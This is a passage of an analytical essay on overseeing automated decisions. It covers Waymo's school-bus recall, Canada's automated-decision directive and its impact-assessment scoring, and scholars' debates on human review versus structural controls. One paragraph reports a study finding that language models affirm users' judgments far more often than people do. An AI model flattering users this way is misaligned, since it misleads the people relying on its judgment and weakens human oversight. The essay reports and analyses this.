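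Waymo's repair may have fully fixed the fault it was designed for without fixing this one. Cars that passed buses to get out of the buses' way were in a different risk class from cars that waited for an assistant's answer. A structural control protects everyone exposed to the fault it addresses, but not people exposed to a different fault with the same result. Waymo could add another control for this fault, such as making a car stay stopped when its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant replies.

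On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

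Both statements could be true, but neither gives the rate of violations. Citations miss some incidents, including the first one. Schools also close for much of the summer, and Waymo's fleet has changed in size. A fair test would count the stopped school buses the cars met before and after the repair, and compare the share they passed in each period.

#### The control Waymo was asked to use

The Austin district had asked Waymo for a different control, which was to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November 2025, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. The district repeated its request in January.

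Keeping the cars off the road at those hours would have prevented violations from any cause, including the assistant's wrong answer. It would also have cost Waymo some business and left passengers to travel another way, often with a human driver. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, so if Waymo's passengers had switched to drivers like those, the children might have been no safer. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall.

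The district had good evidence of the violations but could only ask Waymo to stop, which Waymo had a financial reason not to do. When the problem was floods or freeway construction, Waymo limited its operations before it had a permanent fix, so it can clearly do this when it considers the risk serious enough.

### Green's institutional oversight

All three organisations imposed their strictest controls after something had gone wrong. Green wants government agencies to do more beforehand. Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing and then get the public or an elected body to approve it.

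The agency's written justification first addresses whether it should use an algorithm at all. Green's proposal would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness and its code and training data are open to examination. The evidence must be stronger when an error would have more serious consequences.

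Green would let software make most decisions that need little discretion if the algorithm is trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add an algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

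An agency that plans to rely on human reviewers must also show they can do the job. Green suggests quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people first, then tests on the staff who would use the system. If the benefits agency's officers caught only one in seven known errors in such a test, the agency couldn't cite their review as a safeguard. After launch, it would have to keep monitoring how officers use the system, including whether their overrides treat racial groups differently.

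Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. Since 2018, city departments there have had to report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's permission after a public meeting. State and federal agencies could publish their plans and respond to comments, as American agencies already do when they make regulations.

Under Green's proposal, Wisconsin would have had to show that judges could compensate for the flaws in COMPAS, instead of leaving critics of *Loomis* to show that they couldn't. The proposal would also make it harder to blame a front-line officer for missing errors if the agency's leaders had approved the system without testing whether anyone could catch those errors.

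Refusing an algorithm also has drawbacks, because people then make the decisions and may make them badly. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges were less accurate than the algorithm they overrode. Green correctly replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its decision-making in other ways. But an approval process should compare the proposed system with what the agency would actually do instead, not with an ideal alternative.

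### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada already requires some controls of this kind. Its federal government has had a directive on automated decisions since 2019 and last amended it on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest changes increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing and monitoring.

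The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, including those that only give an officer a score or a summary. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid it by hiring someone to sign off on the software's output, as the warehouse company might under a law that covers only "solely automated" decisions. Like the EU AI Act's duties on providers, the Canadian requirements apply to the system as a whole.

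Before building a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. The department repeats the assessment before launch and publishes the result. Higher levels carry more requirements. The table compares this with Green's proposal. Details on approval, human involvement and training come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

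| | Green's proposal | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification | Required, including whether the decision suits an algorithm | Assessment asks for the reasons for automating |
| Banned uses | Yes | None listed |
| Outside experts | Open testing and public review | Peer review from Level II |
| Human involvement | Only where tests show that it works | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
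| Preparing reviewers | Tests of whether they catch errors | Training courses at Levels III and IV |
| Approval | Public or elected body | Department's top official at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV |

Canada comes closest to Green's proposal at Level IV, because the Treasury Board is a committee of elected ministers. It differs most in what it expects of reviewers. The 2023 text requires a human decision-maker for the most serious decisions and staff trained to oversee the system, but it does not require a test of whether they can spot the system's mistakes. The June 2025 amendments kept the general structure, and the Government of Canada's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still describes requirements for peer review and human involvement that increase with the level.

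The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* states that the peer review requirement applies from Level II upwards. Outside experts may notice a fault that the department missed. The department must publish the review or a summary of it before launch, so anyone who doubts the system can see what the experts examined.

### How an assessment can understate the risk

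The Canadian assessment produces a score, and small changes to the answers can have large effects. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce that risk, worth up to 75. A department that scores at least 80% on the second group may deduct 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a department's system scores 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III (51% to 75%). If the department also scores 60 points for its protective measures, it reaches the 80% needed for the deduction. Its risk score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 requirements, an officer no longer has to make the final decision, and the department's top official no longer has to approve the system. With 59 points for protective measures, the system would have stayed at Level III.

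Some reward for good protective measures is sensible, since departments need a reason to adopt them. But many of the questions are about whether the department has a process, and having a process for checking data quality doesn't ensure that the data are good.

The rule for unanswered questions is harder to defend. A department that doesn't know the answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for protective measures, because the department gets no credit for something it can't confirm. For risks, it can make a system appear safer the less the department knows about it. If the same department couldn't answer several questions about its data, and this lowered its score from 95 to 83, the system would fall to 49% and Level II without any deduction.

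Peer reviewers might catch this, and the department has to update its assessment if the system changes. A simple reform would give unknown risks the highest score until the department knows the answer.

A system can also be exempt from assessment, because the directive doesn't apply to software that only automates calculations or follows clear criteria in legislation. Adding up wages looks like a calculation, so the benefits agency might claim the exemption for the software that counted them twice. Its case would be weak, because the guide includes data matching among its examples of covered systems. Simple software can still do harm, as Robodebt did with income averaging that was only division, but the exemption reflects a common belief that such software is safe.

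### Faults nobody has thought of

An assessment before launch can consider only the faults that somebody has thought of. Waymo's recall for flooded roads covers software going back to March 2022, but the company says the incident that led to the recall happened in April 2026. Waymo introduced the school bus fault after its cars were already on the road, in an update meant to improve them, so no approval before launch could have caught it.

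Some controls can catch faults whatever their cause. The benefits agency could make its software halt when the number of stopped payments reaches three times the usual monthly level. If the software normally stops 200 payments a month, a fault that suddenly stops another 1,000 will trip the limit. But a fault that adds 350 wrong stops every month will stay below the limit and affect 4,200 payments in a year. A lower limit would catch it but would also halt the software more often when nothing was wrong. The agency therefore also needs random audits, which can find steady faults.

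Narrowing a system's use also helps with unknown faults, because a system that does less has fewer ways to cause harm. If the agency's software could flag payments but not stop them, a fault that nobody had predicted would at worst waste officers' time or mislead them. But the software would no longer save the agency much work.

### Rules that conflict

A rule that suits most cases can harm people whose circumstances its designers overlooked. If benefits software discards the second of two identical wage reports, it protects workers at a supermarket that reports their wages twice, but it also ignores half the income of a claimant with two part-time jobs that pay the same amount. The agency would overpay that claimant every month and might later demand the money back. The designers could avoid some of these errors by also comparing employers' names, but the software would then count wages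 twice if one employer reported them under two names.

Sensible rules can also conflict. Waymo's cars went wrong when they put keeping out of a school bus's way above waiting while children cross. Ranking the rules solved that conflict, but every new rule has to fit into the ranking, and engineers can't test every combination that might come up on a street.

Detroit's requirement for independent evidence involves a trade-off that no redesign will remove. Police who have only a match and a line-up can't arrest a suspect, even one who may well be guilty. Under the settlement, some offenders will go free so that fewer innocent people go to jail. Green's public approval process is meant for choices like this, which depend more on values than on technical knowledge.

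### Operators who control the controls

The organisation that runs a system usually has the best information about it and the most to lose from stopping it. Waymo's own committees decided when to repair the school bus fault and whether to call the repair a recall. In Canada, the senior official responsible for a programme is also responsible for assessing its software. A department that wants an exception needs approval from that official and the chief information officer before it applies to a government-wide board.

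This arrangement can make repairs faster. Waymo finished installing its repair 18 days after deciding on it, and a regulator would probably have needed longer just to understand the fault. But a company can withhold information from the people who are supposed to check its work. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. The House committee found that Boeing didn't tell the FAA about a simulator test in which one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation, with a result the pilot considered catastrophic.

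Outsiders are in a stronger position if they have their own data. Austin's school district didn't need Waymo to report the violations, because its buses had filmed them. Benefit claimants have no comparable data, since the agency holds almost all the records. An independent auditor with access to those records could partly make up for this, as long as the agency can't choose which files the auditor reviews or end the auditor's contract for finding too many errors.

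Giving outsiders the power to stop a system creates a different risk. A regulator may shut down a useful system after one widely reported accident because it will be blamed for the next accident but not for the benefits people lose. An emergency suspension that expires after a few weeks unless the regulator publicly justifies it would limit both the bias toward stopping systems and the bias toward leaving them running.

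### Repairs that fail everywhere at once

A structural control applies to every case, so a mistake in the control can affect every case. An officer who misunderstands a new instruction harms only that officer's claimants, but an agency that programs the instruction wrongly puts everyone's claim at risk by the next morning. Waymo's fleet received both the school bus fault and its later repair through updates.

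Releasing a repair to a small share of cases first limits the damage if the repair is faulty, but it leaves the old fault in place longer for everyone else. Suppose the payroll fault causes 60 wrong stops a month, and the agency has a repair that will end them but might contain a mistake that causes 200 new ones. If the agency tries the repair on 5% of decisions for a month, the old fault will still cause 57 wrong stops among the other 95%, but a bad repair will cause only 10 new ones instead of 200. If the agency would need a month to notice the mistake either way, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad repair is above 30% (57 ÷ 190).

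That chance would be high if the agency had tested the change well. The trial makes more sense when a bad repair could do far more harm than the fault it replaces, or when the agency can protect people in the meantime by switching off automatic stops. Waymo released its school bus repair in stages over 12 days, and the last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, three days before the release was complete.

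## What case review does that structural controls cannot

A structural control can work as intended and still treat someone unjustly. Suppose a benefits agency stops a claimant's payments for a month after two missed appointments with a job adviser. It adopted the rule to keep people looking for work, and 95% of claimants who miss two appointments have no good reason. One claimant, Maria, missed both because her sister had died and she was arranging the funeral and finding a school for her sister's children.

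If a claimant misses appointments because a relative has died, the software may record the absences and apply the rule correctly, and an auditor would mark the decision as right. The agency could add an exception for bereavement, but it would have to define which relatives count and for how long. That exception would not help a claimant who missed appointments while hiding from a violent partner. An officer with the authority to depart from the rule could help both claimants, even if nobody had foreseen either situation.

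### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought it was "not possible to pronounce rightly in general terms" about human behaviour, a line Binns quotes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019).

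Giving the software more data doesn't remove the problem. A model that uses 200 facts about each claimant sorts people into smaller groups than one that uses five, but it still gives the same answer to everyone with the same 200 facts. If a sister's death isn't among those facts, Maria gets the same answer as someone who stayed in bed. Geddes (2022) makes a similar complaint in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from patterns in a population instead of careful evaluation of one person.

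People generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using only a few facts could accurately model judges' bail decisions, which suggests that judges often pay less attention to individual circumstances than defenders of discretion hope. But a simple model can predict most decisions and still miss the few in which an unusual fact changed the result. The paper also acknowledges that a person may need to override a rule when the data are wrong or the case is unusual.

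A stronger objection is that a language model can now read Maria's letter and weigh a reason that no programmer listed, so it could do part of what Binns reserves for people. The case for a human reviewer then depends less on what software can consider than on who should make the judgment and be accountable for it.

Binns also cautions that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that organisations may provide it unevenly. If Maria gets an officer's attention because she writes a good letter, while a claimant who can barely write loses a month's income for the same absences, the review has helped Maria but created a new unfairness. The few bail judges who improved on the algorithm show that good discretion exists, but a claimant can't choose which officer reviews the case.

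### Dignity and being heard

Some people object to automated decisions even when they have no complaint about the result. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experimental studies of how people judge algorithmic decisions. Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. Knowing that software had made the decision could either raise or ease concerns about justice.

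Maria might also want someone to listen to her even if she loses. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses research by Tom Tyler and others that links being heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though other researchers have challenged that evidence. A structural control can't provide this because it doesn't involve listening to anyone.

Huq doubts that dignity is a reason to prefer human decision-makers. A benefits officer may judge someone in minutes, hear embarrassing details about their life and dislike them. Many people on welfare already feel stigmatised and might prefer to deal with a machine. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may eventually demand decisions by AI.

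These are good reasons not to force every claimant to face an officer, but weaker reasons to deny a hearing to anyone who asks, since people who find the officer more humiliating than the software don't have to request one.

### Faults that only a complaint reveals

An auditor can compare a decision with the agency's records, but a claimant may know something the records leave out. Suppose the agency's letters to some rural addresses arrive after the appointments they announce. The file shows that the software sent a letter, the claimant didn't come, and the software stopped the payment as the rule requires. An auditor couldn't find the fault by reading the file, but the claimant has an envelope with a late postmark as evidence of it.

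Complaints can reveal such a fault even when hardly anyone complains. If it affects 60 people a year and each has a 5% chance of complaining, only about three will complain, so review leaves most of the losses in place. But the chance of at least one complaint is:

*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%*

Appeals can expose a fault even when they are far too rare to correct it. This assumes that people decide independently whether to complain and that somebody at the agency recognises what a complaint means. But if each person has only a one-in-1,000 chance of complaining, the agency has only a 6% chance of hearing from anyone within the year.

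A complaint can help to end a faulty practice as well as reveal it. Deanna Amato's challenge to one debt, for example, helped to end income averaging for everyone. Huq opposes a general right to human review but accepts that such review, alongside audits, may help to diagnose systemic problems.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq begins with a case that seems to support such a right. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who writes that the mistake was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

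Huq answers that appeals will come from the Catherine Taylors, who deserve help, and also from people Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors, whose claims the software correctly refused and who hope to persuade an official otherwise. Who appeals may depend more on money, education and social class than on the strength of the case. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest their children's deservedly low grades and win.

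The missed-appointments rule shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 claimants a year miss two appointments, 50 of them for good reasons, and all 1,000 appeal. Officers believe 40 of the 50 who had good reasons, but also 76 of the 950 who did not.

| | Rule alone | With appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Payments wrongly stopped | 50 | 10 |
| Payments wrongly continued | 0 | 76 |
| Total errors | 50 | 86 |

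Review produces more errors in total, as Huq warns. It is still worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment does more than 1.9 times as much harm as wrongly continuing one (76 ÷ 40), which is very probably true for people with no savings. Huq is right that wrongful approvals also do harm, including leaving less money for other claimants.

Huq cites American federal sentencing as evidence from a real system. After the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial gaps. These findings are a reason to be wary of discretion, but they don't measure errors, and Huq acknowledges that a difference between judges isn't necessarily unjustified. The change also affected sentencing generally, whereas an appeals officer hears only from people who complain.

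Huq also considers a narrower right, under which people could appeal only if the software's score put them just above the cutoff. This would focus reviewers on doubtful predictions. But it would exclude Maria, because there was no doubt that she had missed two appointments. A prediction can be clear-cut on the recorded facts even when the record lacks the fact that matters.

#### Whether the law allows an exception

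A law may leave an officer no room to consider unexpected facts. Huq contrasts a speed limit of 50 miles an hour with an instruction to drive reasonably. A driver who breaks the limit gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty. Similarly, if the law requires an agency to stop payments after two missed appointments whatever the reason, a recipient who had a good reason for missing them can have a hearing and still lose.

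A serious objection to promising individual justice through review alone is that a reviewer who cannot depart from the rule can correct a factual error, such as a wrongly recorded absence, but not an unjust result that the rule itself produces. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether reviewers may depart from the rule and on what grounds.

#### Judging people by statistics

Huq has no general objection to using population-wide evidence for predictions, since governments rely on it when they require seat belts or vaccinations. Using it to decide what somebody did is different. Suppose a benefits agency demanded repayment from everyone whose profile made fraud 90% likely. Honest claimants with that profile would have to repay too, so the penalty would give nobody with the profile a reason to stay honest.

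Huq treats this mainly as a problem for the government, which wants to deter fraud, and notes that most official uses of machine learning are predictions. But the honest claimant also has a complaint. The agency has accused them of doing something, and they can reasonably ask for evidence about their own conduct. A structural control could require such evidence, as Detroit's police settlement does, and a reviewer would then have to judge it.

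#### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human one. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common industry standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, which means that a model's estimates match actual frequencies, so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to do what it predicts. Audits and tests would check the whole system, and people could challenge its quality in court.

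Unlike a review of Taylor's file, the proposal pressures the agency to repair the fault. Huq worries that correcting cases one at a time can even delay a repair by making a deficient system tolerable. Crootof and colleagues describe a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", in which lawmakers respond to a machine's weakness by adding a person. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

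But Huq's alternative offers little to Taylor. Huq says that an error alone doesn't establish a legal or moral wrong, because every system makes errors, and compares this with criminal trials, where society accepts that courts will convict some innocent people. Yet people who are convicted can appeal. Taylor could use her own papers to show that the background check was wrong about her, but she would need data about thousands of strangers to prove that the system was badly calibrated.

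Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly to arguments that start from how badly people make decisions. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of human and machine flaws can miss.

Huq partly agrees, because the proposal excludes decisions that have an ethical element, nothing suitable to predict, or too little data. Whether a sister's death excuses two missed appointments is an ethical question, so these limits leave room for individual justice. Green combines the two positions similarly, accepting that a general right to a human decision may be unwise but insisting on human judgment where a decision requires ethical and contextual analysis.

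### Douek on content moderation

Even good case review may be the wrong tool for a system that makes millions of decisions. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), law professor Evelyn Douek criticises the common view of social media companies as courts, with moderators applying rules to one post at a time and users appealing the results. This view leads lawmakers to demand more appeals, but Douek wants them to regulate the decisions that companies make before any case arises. Pluralistic (2022) describes the system Douek criticises as a "decision factory" that makes billions of judgments.

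Scale is part of the problem. If a platform removes five million posts a day, users appeal 3% of the removals and each appeal takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 12,500 hours of work a day. That would require more than 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts, which a very large company could afford.

Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the harder problem of deciding how sensitive the platform's software should be to threats. Suppose the platform could make it more sensitive, removing 10,000 more real threats a day but also 30,000 more jokes. A reviewer who restores one of the jokes may be right about it, but somebody still has to compare the harm to the people threatened with the harm to the people silenced. Appeals come mostly from people whose posts the platform removed, so even a careful count of them would give a lopsided view of those harms.

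According to a Jotwell review of an earlier draft, Douek's alternative is to treat moderation as administration and learn from administrative law instead of from courts. This resembles Mashaw's case for quality assurance in benefits offices.

#### Replies to Douek

Kate Klonick, whose work Douek cites as part of the standard picture, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. Klonick agrees that moderation is a complex system but says that scholars had described it that way for years and that Douek based the standard picture on a selective reading of eight works. The dispute matters more for academic credit than for the value of appeals.

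Klonick's other objections matter more here. Individual decisions are part of the system, so understanding the system requires studying them too. Presenting appeals and systemic regulation as alternatives could also endanger procedural protections that users only recently won. Douek's proposals would have a government agency oversee the least visible parts of moderation, which Klonick considers far from modest. If officials pressed a platform to suppress criticism of the government, a user's right to an explanation and an appeal might be one of the few ways to expose that pressure.

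Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation and forbids them to decide those complaints solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that having a person look at every complaint would be counterproductive, and that human review should aim to improve the automated system rather than correct individual decisions.

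This would make better use of reviewers' time, especially if they studied groups of similar complaints in depth. But a user who depends on their account for a living needs an answer about that account, and may reasonably resent being treated only as a source of data. A platform could let software handle routine complaints under human supervision and reserve full review for serious losses and a random sample of the rest.

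### Kaminski's two-part governance

In *Binary Governance* (2019), Margot Kaminski argues for both case review and structural controls. She distinguishes three reasons for regulating algorithms. Instrumental concerns are about preventing errors, bias and other bad results. Dignitary concerns are about respecting people as individuals, and justificatory concerns are about whether the reasons behind a decision are legitimate.

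Better testing can address instrumental concerns without anyone speaking to Maria, but it can't give her a chance to respond or an explanation of why the agency considered her absence inexcusable. Kaminski therefore argues that only individual rights can fully address the dignitary and justificatory concerns, and proposes combining them with systemic regulation that government and companies develop together. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) similarly proposes a right to contest AI decisions in addition to systemic rules.

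Kaminski sees the GDPR, with its individual rights and advance risk assessments, as an example of this combination. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* examines how those assessments can connect the two parts. For instance, if an agency has to document for an assessment how its software treats missed appointments, it could use the same analysis to explain a decision to Maria.

This arrangement relies on cooperation with the companies being regulated, which is a weakness because they may know much more than the regulator and have reasons to keep it that way. Kaminski recognises this and says the arrangement will fail without accountability to the public and the people affected. Individual rights can help, because a company finds it harder to describe its system as harmless when people can contest the system's decisions.

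Case review and structural controls can also interfere with each other. Officers who spend all week on hearings have no time to look for patterns, and a company may offer an appeal to avoid stricter limits on its system. An agency can reduce the first problem by setting aside staff for systemic work. The second is harder to solve because lawmakers notice an appeals process more easily than a missing limit.

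### The people around the reviewer

Combining case review with systemic control requires people to pass information between the two. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among people as well as on the match between one reviewer and one machine. Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who find that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing develops through interaction. On this view, an agency can't train an officer in oversight once and expect the skill to transfer to any other office.

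Banks describes relationships among the professionals who use a system, between those professionals and its developers, and between the professionals and the people affected. AI may weaken the relationships among professionals by making an answer look so certain that nobody asks a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. This suggests why professional reviewers might stop consulting one another, though the study doesn't show that they do.

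The heart-sound trial gives a rough idea of how much colleagues could help. Six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. If physicians like these had worked in teams of four and compared notes, about 41% of the teams would have included at least one who mentioned it (1 − 0.875⁴). This assumes that team members notice the change independently and that the others listen.

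What happens after an officer notices a problem depends on the officer's relationships with developers. An officer who knows someone on the software team can ask whether two wage reports should count twice, which an override button alone doesn't allow. Banks's essay offers a theory of oversight but doesn't test whether better relationships prevent more harm. An agency could test this cheaply by having programmers sit in on a few appeals each month at some offices and comparing how quickly those offices and others find faults.

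### Choosing between case review and structural control

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) suggests assigning human involvement by risk. AI would decide low-risk matters alone, people would supervise medium-risk ones, and people would make the final decision when the risk is high. But the level of risk doesn't show whether a person can reduce it. Pilots had the final say over the 737 MAX's faulty software, and two fatal crashes still occurred. The answers to five other questions are more useful for deciding when to involve a person.

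| Question | Favours case review | Favours structural control |
|---|---|---|
| Do the errors share a cause? | No, they come from one-off slips or personal circumstances | Yes, the same rule, data or weakness produces them |
| Can the organisation undo the harm? | Yes, quickly and fully | No, so protection must come before the decision takes effect |
| How many decisions are there? | Few enough to examine properly | Too many to examine properly |
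| Does the answer depend on context? | Yes, in ways nobody can list in advance | No, software can measure the relevant facts |
| Can the affected people complain? | Yes, they know about the decision and can challenge it | No, they don't know about it or lack the means |

Case review is still possible when a decision could cause irreversible harm, but it can't wait for an appeal. If the decision also depends on context, a person needs to examine it before it takes effect and have enough time to do so. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes weighing how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. Those factors can help an organisation decide which cases need the most attention.

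The questions lead to different arrangements for some of the decisions discussed so far:

| Decision | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping payments over duplicate wages | Structural control, with appeals as a backup | One cause, and software can identify most duplicates |
| Stopping payments after missed appointments | An officer hears the claimant first, and auditors look for patterns | Good reasons vary too much to list |
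| Removing social media posts | Systemic limits and audits, with full review of serious losses | High volume, but some posts depend on context |
| Running a coding agent's commands | Block clearly dangerous actions, and ask the user about a few doubtful ones | Some harm is permanent, but only the user knows what they authorised |
| Pushing an aircraft's nose down | Structural control, with trained pilots as a backup | Seconds to respond and no way to undo a crash |

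Case review and structural controls are often both necessary because one decision can go wrong in different ways. The missed-appointments rule is unjust to Maria for a reason specific to her, and an officer can fix that by excusing her absence. Late letters affect everyone at certain addresses, so the agency has to change when it sends them.

The hardest decisions depend on context, can cause permanent harm and affect people who can't complain. When a child-welfare hotline receives a report, a family can object to an unnecessary investigation, but a small child can't appeal a decision not to investigate. If the county reviewed only complaints, it would hear far more about unnecessary investigations than about children it had wrongly failed to check on. It needs staff to consider every report before deciding, and auditors to follow up a random sample of the reports staff turned away. If there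 are too many reports for staff to consider properly, the county needs more staff rather than software that closes the remaining reports, which would give the least protection to the children least able to object.
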